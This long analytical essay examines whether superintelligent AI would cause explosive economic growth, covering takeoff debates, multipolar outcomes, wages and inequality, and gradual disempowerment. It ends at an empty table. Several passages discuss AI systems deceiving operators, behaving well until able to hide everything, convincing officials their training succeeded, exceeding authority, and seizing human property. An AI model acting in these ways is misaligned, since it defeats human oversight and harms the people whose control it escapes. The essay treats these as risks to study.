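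In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a simpler proposal, which he called "tool AI". His model was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route, while the driver decides whether to take it. A tool AI would likewise work out the best plan for some purpose and show it to a person, without carrying it out.

Neither proposal implies that AI would only boost productivity. If services did every task that workers do, capital would replace labour, and the growth models would predict an explosion even if none of the services had goals. Drexler's argument is therefore about who stays in control, and someone who accepts it still needs another reason to expect slow growth.

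Competition is the main reason to doubt that a world of services and tools would last. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, an AI needs one minute for each, and a person needs ten minutes to check each result. The job takes about 18 hours if the person checks every step, but less than two if they check only the final result. A company that trusts its AI enough to check only the final result will finish about ten jobs in the time a rival that checks every step finishes one. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which act for themselves may also learn better, since they can choose what to try next.

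Checks also become harder to justify as AI improves. Suppose a check costs $10 and an undetected error costs $2,000. If the AI errs once in 100 steps, a check saves $20 on average and is worth making. If it errs once in 1,000 steps, a check saves only $2, so a sensible manager drops it. A hospital or power company might keep its checks because an error could cost millions. But even a company that risked a disaster might not find checks worth paying for if most of the damage fell on other people.

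Nobody in this example wants a machine that overrides orders, but the company gives up the checks that would have shown whether its machine obeys them. The lack of demand for disobedient machines is therefore reassuring only if developers can tell which machines are disobedient. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of an AI without first giving it the right goals, that this requires no scientific breakthrough, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work. However, during 2026, AI agents at more than one company exceeded the authority their developers had given them, which suggests that control is at least not automatic.

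Another difficulty is that more capable systems could follow the limited ones. In the same online discussion, a participant described controllable machines that were better than people at some tasks and average at others. Someone who thought the economic question was confused replied that GPT-4 already fitted this description, since it was far better than people at inferring facts about an author from a text. GPT-4's existence was no reason to think that more capable systems wouldn't follow. People who expect AI to stay limited need to explain what would keep every laboratory from building a more capable system, year after year.

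That condition is hard to meet. If the chance that somebody would build a singularity-creating superintelligence were 2 percent each year, it would be about 64 percent over 50 years. The annual chance might also rise. If better software cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, a project that requires 100,000 chips today would require about 400 in five years, and many more organizations could attempt it.

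Drexler argues that a newly built agent would face many highly capable services, some of them specialized in detecting and resisting it. These limited systems would then protect the service-based arrangement that produced them. This seems plausible if the agent is only slightly more capable than the services. If takeoff is abrupt, the protection depends on whether people started using the services for defence early enough.

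### Can restraint last?

Developers could also decide together to stop at limited systems. In the summer and autumn of 2026 they showed more willingness to slow down than competition alone would suggest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which the company restarted on 28 August. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for external evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

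Later that month OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, but nobody can enforce it in court.

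All of this is much stronger evidence that companies can delay than that they would stop for good, because they presented the pauses as temporary and Amodei asked for a slower pace without proposing an end point. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that AI needed international rules. He also presented a scenario in which continued AI improvement raised American output by about a third, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*.

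Restraining AI development is also expensive. The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year* reports a warning from the brokerage Dolat Capital that slower development could lengthen the wait for returns while infrastructure spending stays high. The Korea Times puts the cost of the AI buildout at $2.4 trillion. If investors want a 10 percent annual return on that sum, each year of delay costs them $240 billion. Companies might accept that cost after a frightening incident, but it would recur every year the delay continued.

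History offers some evidence that restraint over a technology can last. Scientists have cloned mammals since the 1990s, yet there is no confirmed case of a cloned human child. But few people want a cloned child, and countries lose nothing by not cloning people. Biological weapons are a closer comparison because they could make a country more powerful. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspections, and an agreement on AI would probably need them. Large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories, which would help inspectors for as long as a superintelligence needed one.

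### A capability explosion with ordinary growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in rich countries over the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Their forecast doesn't rely on any limit to AI. They describe themselves as extremely bullish about the technology and think the explosion in capabilities has already started.

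They ask readers to think first about how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then about growth rates. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, the economy has to grow by about 6 percent a year for the next ten to double on schedule. The exercise is a good check on careless forecasts, although it can't show that a surprising level of wealth is impossible.

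Moll and Imas accept that growth theory allows an explosion. They produce one themselves from a standard textbook model in which machines replace labour. Their argument is that such models need five assumptions to hold together:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, and not on goods that still need human work or scarce materials.
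3. Somebody buys the additional output, and firms invest in order to produce it.
4. AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively as a result.

How much people gain from a fall in a product's price depends on how much they spend on it. In 1901 an average American family spent more than 40 percent of its budget on food, so a large fall in food prices would have made it much richer. Farming then became so productive that food now takes about 13 percent, and the same fall in price would matter much less. Similarly, if AI makes legal advice almost free, people may spend the savings on restaurants and land, and further progress in legal AI will add little to GDP.

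Investment could matter just as much. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the same automation leads to either growth rate, depending on how saving responds. Households living paycheck to paycheck lose heavily in the model, and automated producers still need customers who can afford their goods.

If each assumption had a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about 17 percent of the time. But the assumptions aren't independent, because an AI that automated research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere, and firms that saw this happening would have more reason to invest. The chance that all five hold is therefore higher than this calculation gives, perhaps much higher.

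An explosion also probably does not need all five. In the model by Erdil and Besiroglu, growth can explode with no technological progress, so explosive progress in research would help but is not required. Automation may not have to reach the whole economy either. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in one of its models may exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of them. Moll and Imas could reply that such models assume the investment and spending that they question. The disagreement is then about how firms and consumers would behave in an unprecedented boom.

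Other economists' numbers are closer to Moll and Imas's than you would expect from the rhetoric. Jones, who joined Anthropic on leave from Stanford in June 2026, thinks growth might exceed 5 percent if AI eventually automates almost all the weak links. Korinek and colleagues reach 15 percent by 2030 only in their extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even Elon Musk, who has endorsed talk of the economy doubling within a year, guesses American growth will be about 4 percent in 2027. That is within Moll and Imas's range, though much sooner than most economists expect.

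*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet that Moll and Andrew Ho made in August 2026 with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. Moll and Ho, the sceptics, staked $240,000 against $60,000. These odds are fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, so the sceptics should think the chance is lower than that and their opponents should think it is higher. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) would side with Moll but treats the disagreement as genuine.

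The parties agreed to measure growth from the previous peak, because otherwise an economy that fell from 100 to 85 and recovered within a year would count as growing by 18 percent. They also agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If the government stops publishing the figures, a neutral arbiter decides.

The bet is still only a partial test of Moll and Imas's thesis. Growth of 12 percent in 2032 would win Moll his money and refute the claim that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely. The odds are also a poor measure of what the other side believes. Money would be worth less to MacAskill in a world that had just become 15 percent richer in a year, and worth nothing if a superintelligence had abolished property or killed everyone. Somebody who expected either of those outcomes would have little reason to bet on growth at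 any odds. (MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks.)

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), by another sceptic, observes that the two groups have continued to disagree even when they had a financial incentive to agree. It suggests that the disagreement comes more from their prior beliefs than from their views of AI itself. An economist who starts from two centuries of steady growth needs a great deal of evidence to expect a break from that trend, while a technologist who starts from AI's recent progress expects a break unless the evidence points elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think their own view is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. If so, it would be a mistake to average Acemoglu's forecast with one of explosive growth and plan for the result.

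Even if superintelligence arrived abruptly, law firms, hospitals and households would take years to change their habits. Growth might therefore rise only gradually if the superintelligence depended on customers adopting it. The case for slow absorption is weaker if it could act on its own, because its effects wouldn't have to wait for adoption.

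## Could many superintelligences form a lasting economy?

A superintelligence that can act on its own may still have to deal with others like it. An outcome is multipolar if several independent superintelligences, or groups that control them, hold power for a long time. Economists would still have something to study in that world, because parties that own different things and can refuse each other's offers have reason to trade. But several superintelligences would have to arise at about the same time, and then neither destroy one another nor merge.

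### One project or many?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI project would leave all the others behind. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion.) Yudkowsky thought one probably would, but Hanson thought this very unlikely. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints a passage in which Hanson says that, for this to happen, a small team with tiny resources by world standards would have to find a big innovation in AI architecture, and its AI would then have to quickly outgrow everyone else's.

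Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart understood before almost anyone else that people could use computers to design better computers, but his team never outpaced the rest of the industry. It broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expected AI companies to copy, buy and leak improvements, so that the whole industry might grow very fast without any one company getting far ahead.

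Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools sped up typing but not thinking, which was most of the work. Engelbart's team also got nearly all its progress from other people's work. If a group creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up its progress by half a percent. An AI that did its own research would keep much more of the benefit. Yudkowsky imagined a race to run simulated researchers at 10,000 times human speed. A team that reached that speed one day before its rivals would have about 27 years of research time to itself.

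Hanson thought Yudkowsky was predicting about sixty doublings of capability in roughly a week, or growth by a factor of a billion billion. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of slow work to bring an AI to a critical point, and then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before it mastered nanotechnology, which here means building things atom by atom.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom*, a later comparison of their predictions, suggests postponing judgment on most of the questions. Several companies now build AI by similar methods and stay within months of one another, as Hanson would have expected. But a lead of a few months may matter far more during an intelligence explosion than it does today.

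### What a lead is worth

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarizes his argument that a faster takeoff makes such an advantage more likely. In past technology races, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

How much that lead matters depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every four months, a project with a three-month lead is only 1.7 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every week, the same lead makes the project about 8,000 times as capable.

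| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead | Lead needed to be 10,000 times ahead |
|---|---|---|
| year | 1.2 times | 13 years |
| four months | 1.7 times | 4.4 years |
| month | 8 times | 13 months |
| week | 8,000 times | 13 weeks |

The 10,000 in the last column comes from Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's post. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. The largest AI companies now spend far more than that, so they would need a smaller increase. A project with $100 billion, for example, would need to become about 100 times more productive. That would take less than seven weeks if productivity doubled every week, but more than two years if it doubled every four months.

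If the takeoff accelerates, the gap in capability between two projects widens even if the leader stays the same number of months ahead. Suppose a project's capability is 1 divided by the number of months left until it reaches superintelligence, and its rival is three months behind on the same path. A year before the leader reaches superintelligence, it is 1.25 times as capable as the rival. A month before, it is four times as capable, and a week before, about 14 times. Two projects that look almost level for years could therefore be very unequal in the last few weeks.

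A project might also take control without outproducing everyone. One reader of Grace's post cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that the Spaniards had help from smallpox and many thousands of local allies. But an AI could look for allies too, for example by advising one side in a war. Christiano thought theft was less promising than it sounds, because a company that became economically dominant would be more likely to have its own assets confiscated. His argument is convincing if governments have time to notice what is happening.

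Whoever gets a decisive advantage will dominate the others only if they use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it didn't try to conquer the Soviet Union, though it might well have failed if it had. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use such an advantage.

One AI could be widely used without controlling the world, because its copies could work for thousands of owners with conflicting aims. The number of AI systems therefore doesn't reliably indicate the number of independent powers.

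### War, merger or balance

If takeoff is gradual enough for several superintelligences to arise, they might go to war, but war destroys things that both sides want. For example, two superintelligences might claim the same 100 units of energy. If a war would destroy 20 units and the stronger side would have a 60 percent chance of winning the other 80, fighting is worth 48 units on average to the stronger side and 32 to the weaker. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives the stronger side between 48 and 68 units.

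Peace is harder to keep if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose the stronger side will win 90 percent of the time next month. Fighting will then be worth 72 units to it, so it will demand at least that much, and the weaker side will get at most 28. Fighting now is worth 32 to the weaker side, so it would do better to fight now unless its rival can convincingly promise not to reopen the deal. The political scientist James Fearon described this commitment problem in 1995 as one of the main reasons rational states go to war. Because an abrupt takeoff would shift power quickly, it could lead to war even between projects that started out evenly matched.

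Superintelligences might be better than states at making binding promises. Hanson suggested that AIs could prove they meant what they said by letting each other inspect their minds. The blogger Scott Alexander described a more radical solution in his 2018 essay *The Hour I First Believed*. In a "values handshake", two superintelligences agree to pursue a combination of their goals, weighted by how likely each would have been to win a war between them.

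For example, if one superintelligence wants forests and another wants telescopes, they could build a joint successor that values both. The successor could plant forests where the soil is good and put telescopes in space, which might give each of them more of what it wants than dividing the territory would. If both then shut down, neither would be left to break the agreement.

Each side would have to be sure that the successor had the agreed goals and that the other side hadn't hidden a copy of itself. AI developers can't yet read a system's goals reliably from the numbers that make it up. Superintelligences might be able to, but they would also be better at deceiving one another. They could perhaps build the successor together and check every step. Nobody has shown that such a merger is possible between minds of very different designs, so those who take one for granted are too confident.

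A merger would create a singleton, so economists would again be analyzing a single decision-maker, which might or might not keep prices for its own accounting. Starting with many superintelligences also wouldn't guarantee that any of them would protect people. Yudkowsky warned in the debate that several AIs could compromise with one another and take off together, without any concern for humanity.

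The remaining possibility is a lasting balance. Superintelligences could deter attacks by hiding backup copies that would retaliate, and those in different solar systems would be hard to surprise or govern from a distance. They might also depend on each other. Hanson accused futurists of "dreams of autarky", or imagining future machines as far more self-sufficient than anything in a modern economy. But Yudkowsky pointed out that a typical computer does its calculations on its own chips instead of sending them to distant specialists, even though sending information costs almost nothing.

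Unequal growth would make a balance of power harder to maintain. If two equal powers grow by 35 and 30 percent a year, the faster one will be about 44 times larger after a century. They could reduce the danger by owning shares in each other, which is one of the remedies Hanson proposed for competition between AI developers. But a single war or merger could end the balance in any year, so a multipolar outcome is easier to imagine lasting a few decades than a few thousand years.

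### When superintelligences would trade

Independent superintelligences would trade when buying something took fewer resources than making or seizing it. They would have less reason than people to trade in skills. A hospital hires a surgeon because its accountants can't quickly learn surgery, but an AI that needed a skill might be able to copy the software that has it. If its rivals respected licences, it would pay for a licence once instead of paying for every operation. Energy, land and machines can't be copied like that, so they would probably make up most of the trade.

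Superintelligences with different goals would also have a reason to trade. One that wanted to think as much as possible as soon as possible might trade its distant territory for a more patient one's power stations near the Sun.

Such traders would resemble the agents in economics textbooks more than real people do. Hanson observed that simple models assume selfish agents who live forever, know everything and make no mistakes, so economists usually can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans. He added that AIs might buy and sell parts of their minds.

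Superintelligences might not need posted prices. A shop puts a price on bread because haggling with every customer would take too long. A thousand superintelligences can form 499,500 pairs, and perhaps every pair could negotiate its own deal in a moment. But they would still exchange energy for metal at some ratio, and if one pair's ratio differed much from another's, somebody could profit by buying from one and selling to the other. An economist could treat the ratios as prices and use them to add up output. The prices might be in units of energy or computing power, and people's dollars might not be accepted anywhere.

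### Wages at the cost of a copy

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed picture of an economy with many artificial minds. Its workers are "ems", which are emulations of scanned human brains that run on computers. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and AI developers have gone much further by training neural networks. But Hanson's reasoning about wages applies to any worker that an owner can copy.

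Suppose a programmer earns $60 an hour, and an emulation of her costs $1 an hour to run, including the hardware. At first, each copy earns its owner $59 an hour, so owners keep making copies. As the supply of programmers grows, their pay falls until it reaches $1 an hour and another copy is no longer worth making. If hardware becomes cheaper, pay falls further. These wages cover the cost of running an emulation, but a person who needs $5 an hour to live can't survive on them.

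Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about multipolar scenarios in general. According to *Superintelligence 17*, another of Grace's reading group summaries, he assumed that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, with little regulation and strong legal protection of property. Under these assumptions, wages fall to about the price of the substitute, perhaps below what a person needs to live. The owners of capital receive all the income, which is enormous, and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution.

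He compared human workers to horses. For a long time carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, and the horse population grew. Then cars and tractors replaced them, and the US population fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s.

Population growth could undo redistribution. If every new mind receives an equal share of a common pool, the minds that copy themselves most will soon make up most of the population. A thousand programs that double in number every month would become a billion in 20 months. Bostrom noted that a society could avoid this by requiring parents to provide for their offspring out of their own wealth. It could also give shares only to humans, but then it would have to decide whether emulations count as human.

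The economist Tyler Cowen is more optimistic. He thinks smart machines will always complement some human work. He expects people who are good at working with the machines to become very rich and to employ many others as coaches, companions and other personal servants. He relies partly on the law of comparative advantage, which economists often cite to show that people will always have work.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

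Under the law of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as they differ in what they must give up to produce each thing.

Suppose a machine can draw 100 designs or make 20 deliveries in an hour, while a person can draw one design or make two deliveries. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five designs for every delivery it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. If they agree on a price of two designs per delivery, the person can spend an hour on deliveries and get four designs instead of drawing one. The machine gets two deliveries for four designs instead of giving up ten to make them itself. Both are better off, however large the machine's advantage.

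The law doesn't determine how much the person will earn. The machine makes ten times as many deliveries per hour, so nobody will pay a person more for an hour than it costs to rent the machine for six minutes. If the machine rents for $100 an hour, the person can earn up to $10. If companies build more machines until the rent falls to $1, the person can earn at most 10 cents. Deliveries still pay better than drawing designs, which would bring in one cent an hour. The person still gains from trade, but can't live on the earnings if food and shelter cost more.

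Cheap machines would make many goods cheaper, so a low wage might still buy a lot. But people need land and energy, which machines can also use. If a field could earn more under solar panels than under wheat, the price of bread would have to rise for the farmer to keep growing wheat. Even in 1950, horses had a comparative advantage in something, but this didn't help most of them because their work was worth less than their feed.

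Cowen's personal servants would escape this only if customers were willing to pay extra for a human. Some probably would be, just as people pay to watch human athletes. The number of jobs this creates depends on whether there are rich people and how much they want human company.

The law of comparative advantage also assumes that property is secure. In the example, someone who works 2,000 hours a year, even without pay, saves the machines at most $200. Suppose the land and energy that keep this person alive would be worth $10,000 a year to the machines. A superintelligence would then get far more output by taking the land and energy than by trading with the person. Comparative advantage can explain why two parties trade when neither can rob the other, but something else would have to prevent the robbery, such as the superintelligence's own goals, legal enforcement or a rival.

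### Would old wealth still count?

If wages fall below the cost of living, people have to live on what they own or on what others give them. L Rudolf L's essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that people who are rich when AI takes over all labour may stay rich forever. As Astral Codex Ten summarizes the argument, nobody could then rise by working or by founding a company. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Governments would also have less reason to share the wealth, because they would no longer need educated workers for a strong economy. In the best case, the world would resemble a much richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil.

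Astral Codex Ten's response gives several reasons to doubt that inequality would freeze. One is that voters who tolerate billionaires today might be less tolerant of immortal ones who do nothing. If a fortune grows exactly as fast as the economy before tax and its owner spends none of it, a yearly 2 percent wealth tax would halve its share of the economy about every 34 years. The post describes it as pretty likely that governments will intervene in some such way, if they still control enough AI to do so.

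The largest gap in wealth might also be between generations, rather than between today's billionaires and everyone else. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, a person who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million by the next year, while a neighbour who spent it all would have no savings. People alive at the singularity would all have a head start over anyone born later.

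In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect inequality to grow instead of freezing. They think the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate without limit was wrong about the past, because building more machines made workers scarcer relative to machines, which raised wages and reduced the return on capital. If machines could replace workers completely, this would no longer happen and Piketty's claim would become true. Trammell and Patel therefore favour steep taxes on capital, which countries would probably have to coordinate because owners could move their wealth abroad.

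Small differences in saving can produce this result. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 30 percent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a third of its return, so its fortune grows by only 20 percent a year. After 20 years, the thriftier family is about five times as rich. L Rudolf L's frozen ranking therefore depends on equal saving as well as equal returns.

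Forecasts of lasting or growing inequality assume that someone will enforce the claims of present-day owners. Shareholders rely on courts and police to make a company's managers hand over the profits. If superintelligences ran the company, the courts and the police, shareholders would be paid only if the superintelligences chose to honour their claims.

In the debate, Hanson agreed that future powers wouldn't honour every old claim. If a few people owned every word and charged for its use, for instance, nobody would enforce their rights. But he expected limited rights, such as those to land or sunlight, to survive because the new powers would need them to keep peace among themselves. Even a tiny share of such a rich economy would be plenty for humans to live on. He also thought AIs would find it hard to exterminate humans without threatening the institutions that protected the AIs from one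 another.

Yudkowsky answered that AIs could agree to exclude slow, defenceless and unproductive humans from the system. His view has some historical support. In the 1930s Germany seized the property of its Jewish citizens while its courts went on enforcing contracts among other people. A legal system can evidently rob one group for years and still work for the rest, as long as everyone can tell the groups apart. AIs could easily tell humans from AIs. Hanson's argument would be stronger if nobody could seize human property without damaging AI property, for example because AIs held most of their wealth in companies that humans partly owned.

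The dispute about old wealth therefore depends first on whether people or loyal AI systems keep control of the law. If they do, L Rudolf L is right that capital will matter a great deal, and the remaining disagreement is about taxes and saving. If they don't, shareholders may lose their wealth, as Russian landowners did after the 1917 revolution.

### Losing control without a coup

People could lose control even if no AI seized it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. The effects can reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them. Each step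 may look sensible to the people taking it, so people may never decide to resist.

Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial test of whether voters could keep control of an AI economy. Their governments need little tax from ordinary people, and many of them are dictatorships. Norway stayed a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests voters could keep control if they secured their rights early. An abrupt takeoff would leave little time to do so, but a gradual one would give companies and governments years to become less dependent on people. Astral Codex Ten notes that a gradual takeoff would offer many opportunities to influence events but no central point from which to control them.

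The 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?* takes this development to its limit. In its example, a company that makes electric car batteries replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with machines, because each change raises profits. Later an investment fund run by an algorithm buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. In the simplest case, one company makes mining robots from steel, another uses the robots to mine steel, and the two trade forever without producing anything a person wants.

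The essay also explains why this might not happen. People found the first companies and make the first investments, so every chain of owners should lead back to a person. But a long chain may serve that person badly. If there were 100 layers of companies and each carried out 97 percent of what the layer above intended, only about 5 percent of the original intention would survive. The author doubted that such an economy would develop, because he expected superintelligence to arrive too abruptly.

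Trade between machines has already gone wrong, even with simple programs. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million on Amazon. One program set its price just below the other's, and the other set its price about 27 percent above the first's, so both prices kept rising until somebody noticed.

Researchers have begun to study markets of more capable AI agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify economies of AI agents by how easily money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. They think that, by default, a large agent economy will emerge with few barriers between it and the human one, and they propose designing its rules in advance, for example by using auctions to divide resources fairly. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested AI agents as buyers and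 sellers in a simulated market. The buyers tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a seller's speed 10 to 30 times as valuable as the quality of its offer. A superintelligence would be very unlikely to make that mistake, so the experiment is a better guide to the next few years than to an economy of superintelligences.

Companies like those in *Ascended Economy?* could build mines, factories and spaceships, and national accounts would record very fast growth. A forecast of 30 percent growth could therefore come true in a world where people received none of the output. The essay's most hopeful suggestion is that superintelligent companies might set up a rule of law among themselves to protect that growth, but the essay leaves open whether that law would forbid killing humans.

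## Do forecasters, markets or economic data see it coming?

Growth statistics, bond prices and surveys of forecasters could give some warning of superintelligence. In 2026 none of them showed anything dramatic. How reassuring that is depends on whether the economy would change before superintelligence arrived, which Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about for years.

### Would growth speed up first?

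Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that somebody will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. He reasoned that developers try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should improve fairly smoothly, and a system slightly worse than a superintelligence would already be transforming the economy. On this view, economic growth would pass through 30 percent a year on its way to anything higher. His doubling test for takeoff speed also assumes fairly smooth progress.

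Yudkowsky (2021) expects growth to stay at 5 percent a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Five percent is well above recent American growth, but it wouldn't look like a singularity. He accepts that every invention has forerunners. An almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one, but the earlier pile produced hardly any power.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why a slightly worse AI might have much smaller effects. A small technical difference can make a huge difference in ability. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Greater ability may also not lead to greater output. If a vaccine takes a year to reach patients and its design takes one day of that year, an AI that finishes the design in an hour saves less than a day. Only an AI that could get around the regulators would save the rest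 of the year, and Yudkowsky thinks such an AI would be close to the dangerous kind.

His last reason is that an AI hostile to its operators might change its behaviour suddenly even if its skill at hiding improved smoothly. If it could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing, they would probably catch it, so it would behave well and wait to act until it could hide everything.

Christiano objects to the chimpanzee example because developers select AI systems for usefulness, while evolution never selected chimpanzees for it. This is a good reason not to treat the example as a forecast. But it doesn't show that developers will find profitable, narrow systems long before they find a very general one. Yudkowsky thinks human evolution is evidence that a small change in design can produce many abilities at once.

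Events since then partly support both men. Christiano expected people to be alarmed about AI before superintelligence arrived, while Yudkowsky doubted it because governments had reacted so slowly to Covid. The pauses and the White House accord of 2026 look more like what Christiano predicted. But growth has stayed near its trend, as Yudkowsky expected, even though AI now leads a substantial part of the research at one of the companies that build it. Christiano could reply that superintelligence must still be some way off. If a large, rich country grew by 15 percent without a superintelligence, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view, but ordinary growth is not much evidence against either view.

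Ordinary growth is only limited evidence that superintelligence isn't close. Suppose you think each man is equally likely to be right, and that in either case there is a 20 percent chance of superintelligence within three years. If Christiano is right and superintelligence is that close, growth should already have picked up. It hasn't, so you can rule out that combination. Your overall chance then falls from 20 percent to about 11 percent, and if superintelligence does arrive within three years, it comes without an economic warning.

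Economic growth might be the wrong thing to watch even if takeoff is gradual. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks this could easily come years before growth speeds up, though it could also come years after.

He argues that an AI has to be cheaper than people to take over millions of jobs, but a single AI that cost $1 million a day might still be worth having as the power behind a political faction. It would cost $365 million a year, or about a thousandth of one percent of American GDP, so nobody would notice it in the national accounts. Companies also need years to design new products and build factories, while a coup can succeed in a day. A badly trained AI might not even need a coup if it could convince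 officials that its training had worked and that the people who wanted more safeguards were paranoid.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European empires. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. An economist who watched only world output would have missed the conquest. The precedent is suggestive, but Europeans won their empires with different technologies (ships and guns) from the steam engines that later sped up growth. The same AI systems might both take power and speed up growth, which makes a gap of 150 years unlikely. But a gap of two or three years would be enough for Kokotajlo's argument.

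He also describes two futures in which the doubling test is misleading. In the first, weaker AI systems are very profitable and everyone is alarmed about AI for years, but slow adoption keeps growth at 3 percent until it jumps to 300 percent. This counts as a fast takeoff, although people had plenty of warning. In the second, a government builds a single human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, which makes the takeoff slow by the test even though the decisive event was over almost at once.

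Kokotajlo would rather track other things, such as small AI failures that people can learn from, wider awareness of the risk, and the number of projects near the frontier. He accepts that these are harder to define precisely than GDP. His argument is a good reason not to wait for growth to accelerate before worrying, but statisticians would have little to measure.

### Tests for an approaching singularity

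Economists have also looked for signs that might appear before growth takes off. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether cheap computing was about to make the American economy grow ever faster. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but growth did not keep accelerating. Nordhaus explained that people can't eat electronic output, and that production also needs labour, energy and materials. As with weak links, the outcome in his model depends on how easily information can replace these other things.

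One of Nordhaus's tests uses consumer spending. Suppose the price of a service halves. If people then buy three times as much, they spend 50 percent more on it, and the fast-improving part of the economy becomes more important. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25 percent less, and that part becomes less important. Nordhaus compared prices and spending for 89 categories of American consumption between 1929 and 2012 and found that the second pattern was more common. He concluded from this and his other tests that the singularity was "not near".

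Even passing the consumer test would not have been enough for a singularity in his model. Easy substitution by consumers can raise growth towards the rate of the fastest-improving industry, but unlimited growth requires easy substitution in production.

Nordhaus reached the same conclusion in a 2021 version of the paper, which proposed six signs of an approaching singularity. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses three of them: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock. It leaves out two because they are hard to measure. The remaining sign is a rising ratio of capital to output, but that ratio could fall instead, because each machine may produce more and more once machines can build machines.

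The lab adds several measures of its own, which brings the total to twelve. In June 2026 it rated them as follows.

| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
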